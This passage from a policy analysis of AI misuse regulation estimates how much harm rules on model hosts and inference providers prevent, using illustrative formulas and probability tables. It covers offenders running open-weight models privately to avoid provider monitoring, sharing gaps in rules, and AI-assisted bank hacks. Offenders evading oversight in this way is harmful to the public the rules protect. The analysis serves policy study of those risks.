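If every host and inference provider refused to offer models, people could still run the ones they had already downloaded. Which models they can run depends largely on how much memory their computers have. Developers usually publish models at two bytes per parameter, and users can compress them to about half a byte per parameter with some loss of accuracy. The table gives the approximate memory needed to hold models of three sizes. Running them takes some additional memory.

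| Size of model | At two bytes each | Compressed to half a byte | Where the compressed version fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8 GB | 2 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 15 GB | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 700 billion parameters | 1,400 GB | 350 GB | Several data-centre chips, or a very expensive workstation |

In tests by Goemans and colleagues, a Qwen model of the smallest size matched OpenAI's o3-mini, a commercial reasoning model released in January 2025. A laptop can hold this Qwen model, although the laptop may need much longer to answer. The tests don't establish that the small model could run a long cyberattack.

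Zhipu's model trailed Mythos Preview by five months. The strongest open-weight models are usually too large for a home computer, so someone limited to a home computer will generally be further behind the frontier than that. Image models are much smaller, and many run comfortably on a gaming graphics card. For making sexual deepfakes, a home computer is already a good substitute for an online service, provided its owner can install the software.

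Organised groups can buy better machines. North Korea's state-backed hacking group Kimsuky has run language models offline, according to research by the South Korean security company Genians, described in The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). No inference provider can monitor those models. The attacker in the bank case apparently found it easier to rent access, even though DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models. This suggests that some serious offenders still use channels a regulator could reach because they are convenient, but an offender who expects a provider to notice may decide to run a model privately despite the extra effort.

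### How much harm a rule prevents

A simple formula shows how these factors combine. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Share of harm prevented = coverage × detection × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of harmful activity that passes through the regulated channel. Detection is the share of that activity that the intermediary recognises and stops. Displacement is the share of stopped activity that succeeds through another channel. If coverage is 0.9, detection 0.6 and displacement 0.3, the rule prevents 0.9 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.3), or about 38 percent, of harmful activity.

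An average displacement of 0.3 can hide large differences between users. Suppose casual users make three-quarters of the attempts to create a fake nude, and determined users make the rest. When a host stops them, 10 percent of the casual users and 90 percent of the determined users find another route.

| | Casual users | Determined users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
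| Through the regulated channel | 6,750 | 2,250 | 9,000 |
| Stopped there | 4,050 | 1,350 | 5,400 |
| Succeed elsewhere | 405 | 1,215 | 1,620 |
| Prevented | 3,645 | 135 | 3,780 |

The rule prevents 49 percent of the casual users' attempts and 5 percent of the determined users' attempts, which means 3,780 fewer fake nudes. That is a large reduction, and each fake nude harms someone. The rule is therefore worth having if the burden it imposes is reasonable, even though critics are right that it fails more often than it works, with 6,220 fake nudes remaining.

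The result depends heavily on displacement. If 70 percent of the stopped activity succeeds elsewhere instead of 30 percent, the rule prevents only 16 percent of the harm. Extending the rule to a second platform prevents more, as it would have when Civitai's models moved to Hugging Face. At the 30 percent rate, if all 1,620 displaced attempts go to one other host with the same detection and displacement rates, the extended rule prevents about 680 of them, which raises the share of harm prevented to 45 percent.

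The formula also treats the three factors as independent, but an intermediary that gets better at detection gives its users more reason to leave. The formula also leaves out people who start using a tool because they heard about it through a public ban. Both problems would make the real benefit smaller than 38 percent. The benefit could be larger than the formula suggests if a rule keeps people who would have become regular users from ever starting.

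### When one success is enough

Stopping most attempts is much less reassuring when a single success can cause a catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Suppose that 20 people try independently and a rule far more effective than the one in the previous example stops each of them with probability 0.9. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one gets through.

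| Chance of stopping each person | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 99 percent | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

On average the rule stops 18 of the 20. That would be a great success against fake nudes, but against a pathogen society would still need other defences. To keep the chance that any of the 20 succeeds below 10 percent, the rule would have to stop each one about 99.5 percent of the time. An intermediary that wrongly blocks or misses even 1 percent of its customers can't reach that rate.

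A rule that stops 90 percent of attempts still gives defenders more time to prepare. If the 20 people try one after another, the first to succeed will on average be around the tenth to try, instead of the first.

The bank attacks fall somewhere between these two kinds of harm. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers pointed out in Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) that one offender can attack many targets quickly. A provider that stopped such a person early could spare several banks, but missing them would do far more harm than missing one user of a nudifier.

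The 88 percent figure assumes that the 20 attempts are independent, but real offenders often exploit the same weakness. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that somebody finds a gap in the rule and shares it, so that all 20 get through. If that doesn't happen, the rule stops each person independently, at a rate slightly above 90 percent, which keeps the overall average at 90 percent. The chance of at least one success falls from 88 to about 68 percent, but there is at least a 5 percent chance that everyone succeeds. For a pathogen that spreads by itself, the first release may do most of the damage, so the lower figure is an improvement. For attacks on power companies, 20 successes would be much worse than one. ARTEX is an example of such sharing, since many attackers used one engineer's code.

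Offenders can also try again, so closing an account does little to stop someone who can open another the same afternoon. If each of the 20 offenders makes three independent attempts and the rule stops each attempt with a probability of 0.9, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.8 percent.

Skill changes the calculation more than either of these. Suppose the rule stops each of 19 unskilled people with a probability of 0.99, but stops one skilled person with a probability of only 0.3. The average probability of being stopped is nearly 96 percent, better than in the original example, yet at least one person gets through about 75 percent of the time. Almost all of that risk comes from the skilled person. A regulator who looked only at the average would overestimate how safe the public was.

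Friction for unskilled users is still useful, because AI may be making more of them dangerous. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks. President Lee Jae Myung said it had become possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*), though the bank attacker's own skill is unknown. If all 20 people in the original example were equally dangerous, and friction discouraged 15 of them from trying, the chance of at least one success would fall from 88 to 41 percent. But friction depends on each step taking some effort, and a packaged tool removes most of the steps, so an unskilled person who would never have assembled ARTEX can install a ready-made copy.

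Someone who gets past a rule may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. If only one in 100 people who gained access to a dangerous model could use it to cause one, the chance of a catastrophe from the 20 attempts would be about 2 percent instead of 88. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it may rise as models improve.

Defences around the target can further lower the chance of a successful attack. South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October, so an attacker who failed at one firm had many others to try. If a rule on AI providers stops 90 percent of would-be attackers and screening by DNA suppliers stops 90 percent of the rest, each attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting past both. With 20 attackers, adding the screening cuts the chance of at least one success from 88 to 18 percent. That calculation assumes that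 the two defences fail for different reasons, but a person skilled enough to run a capable model privately may also know which DNA suppliers don't screen their orders.
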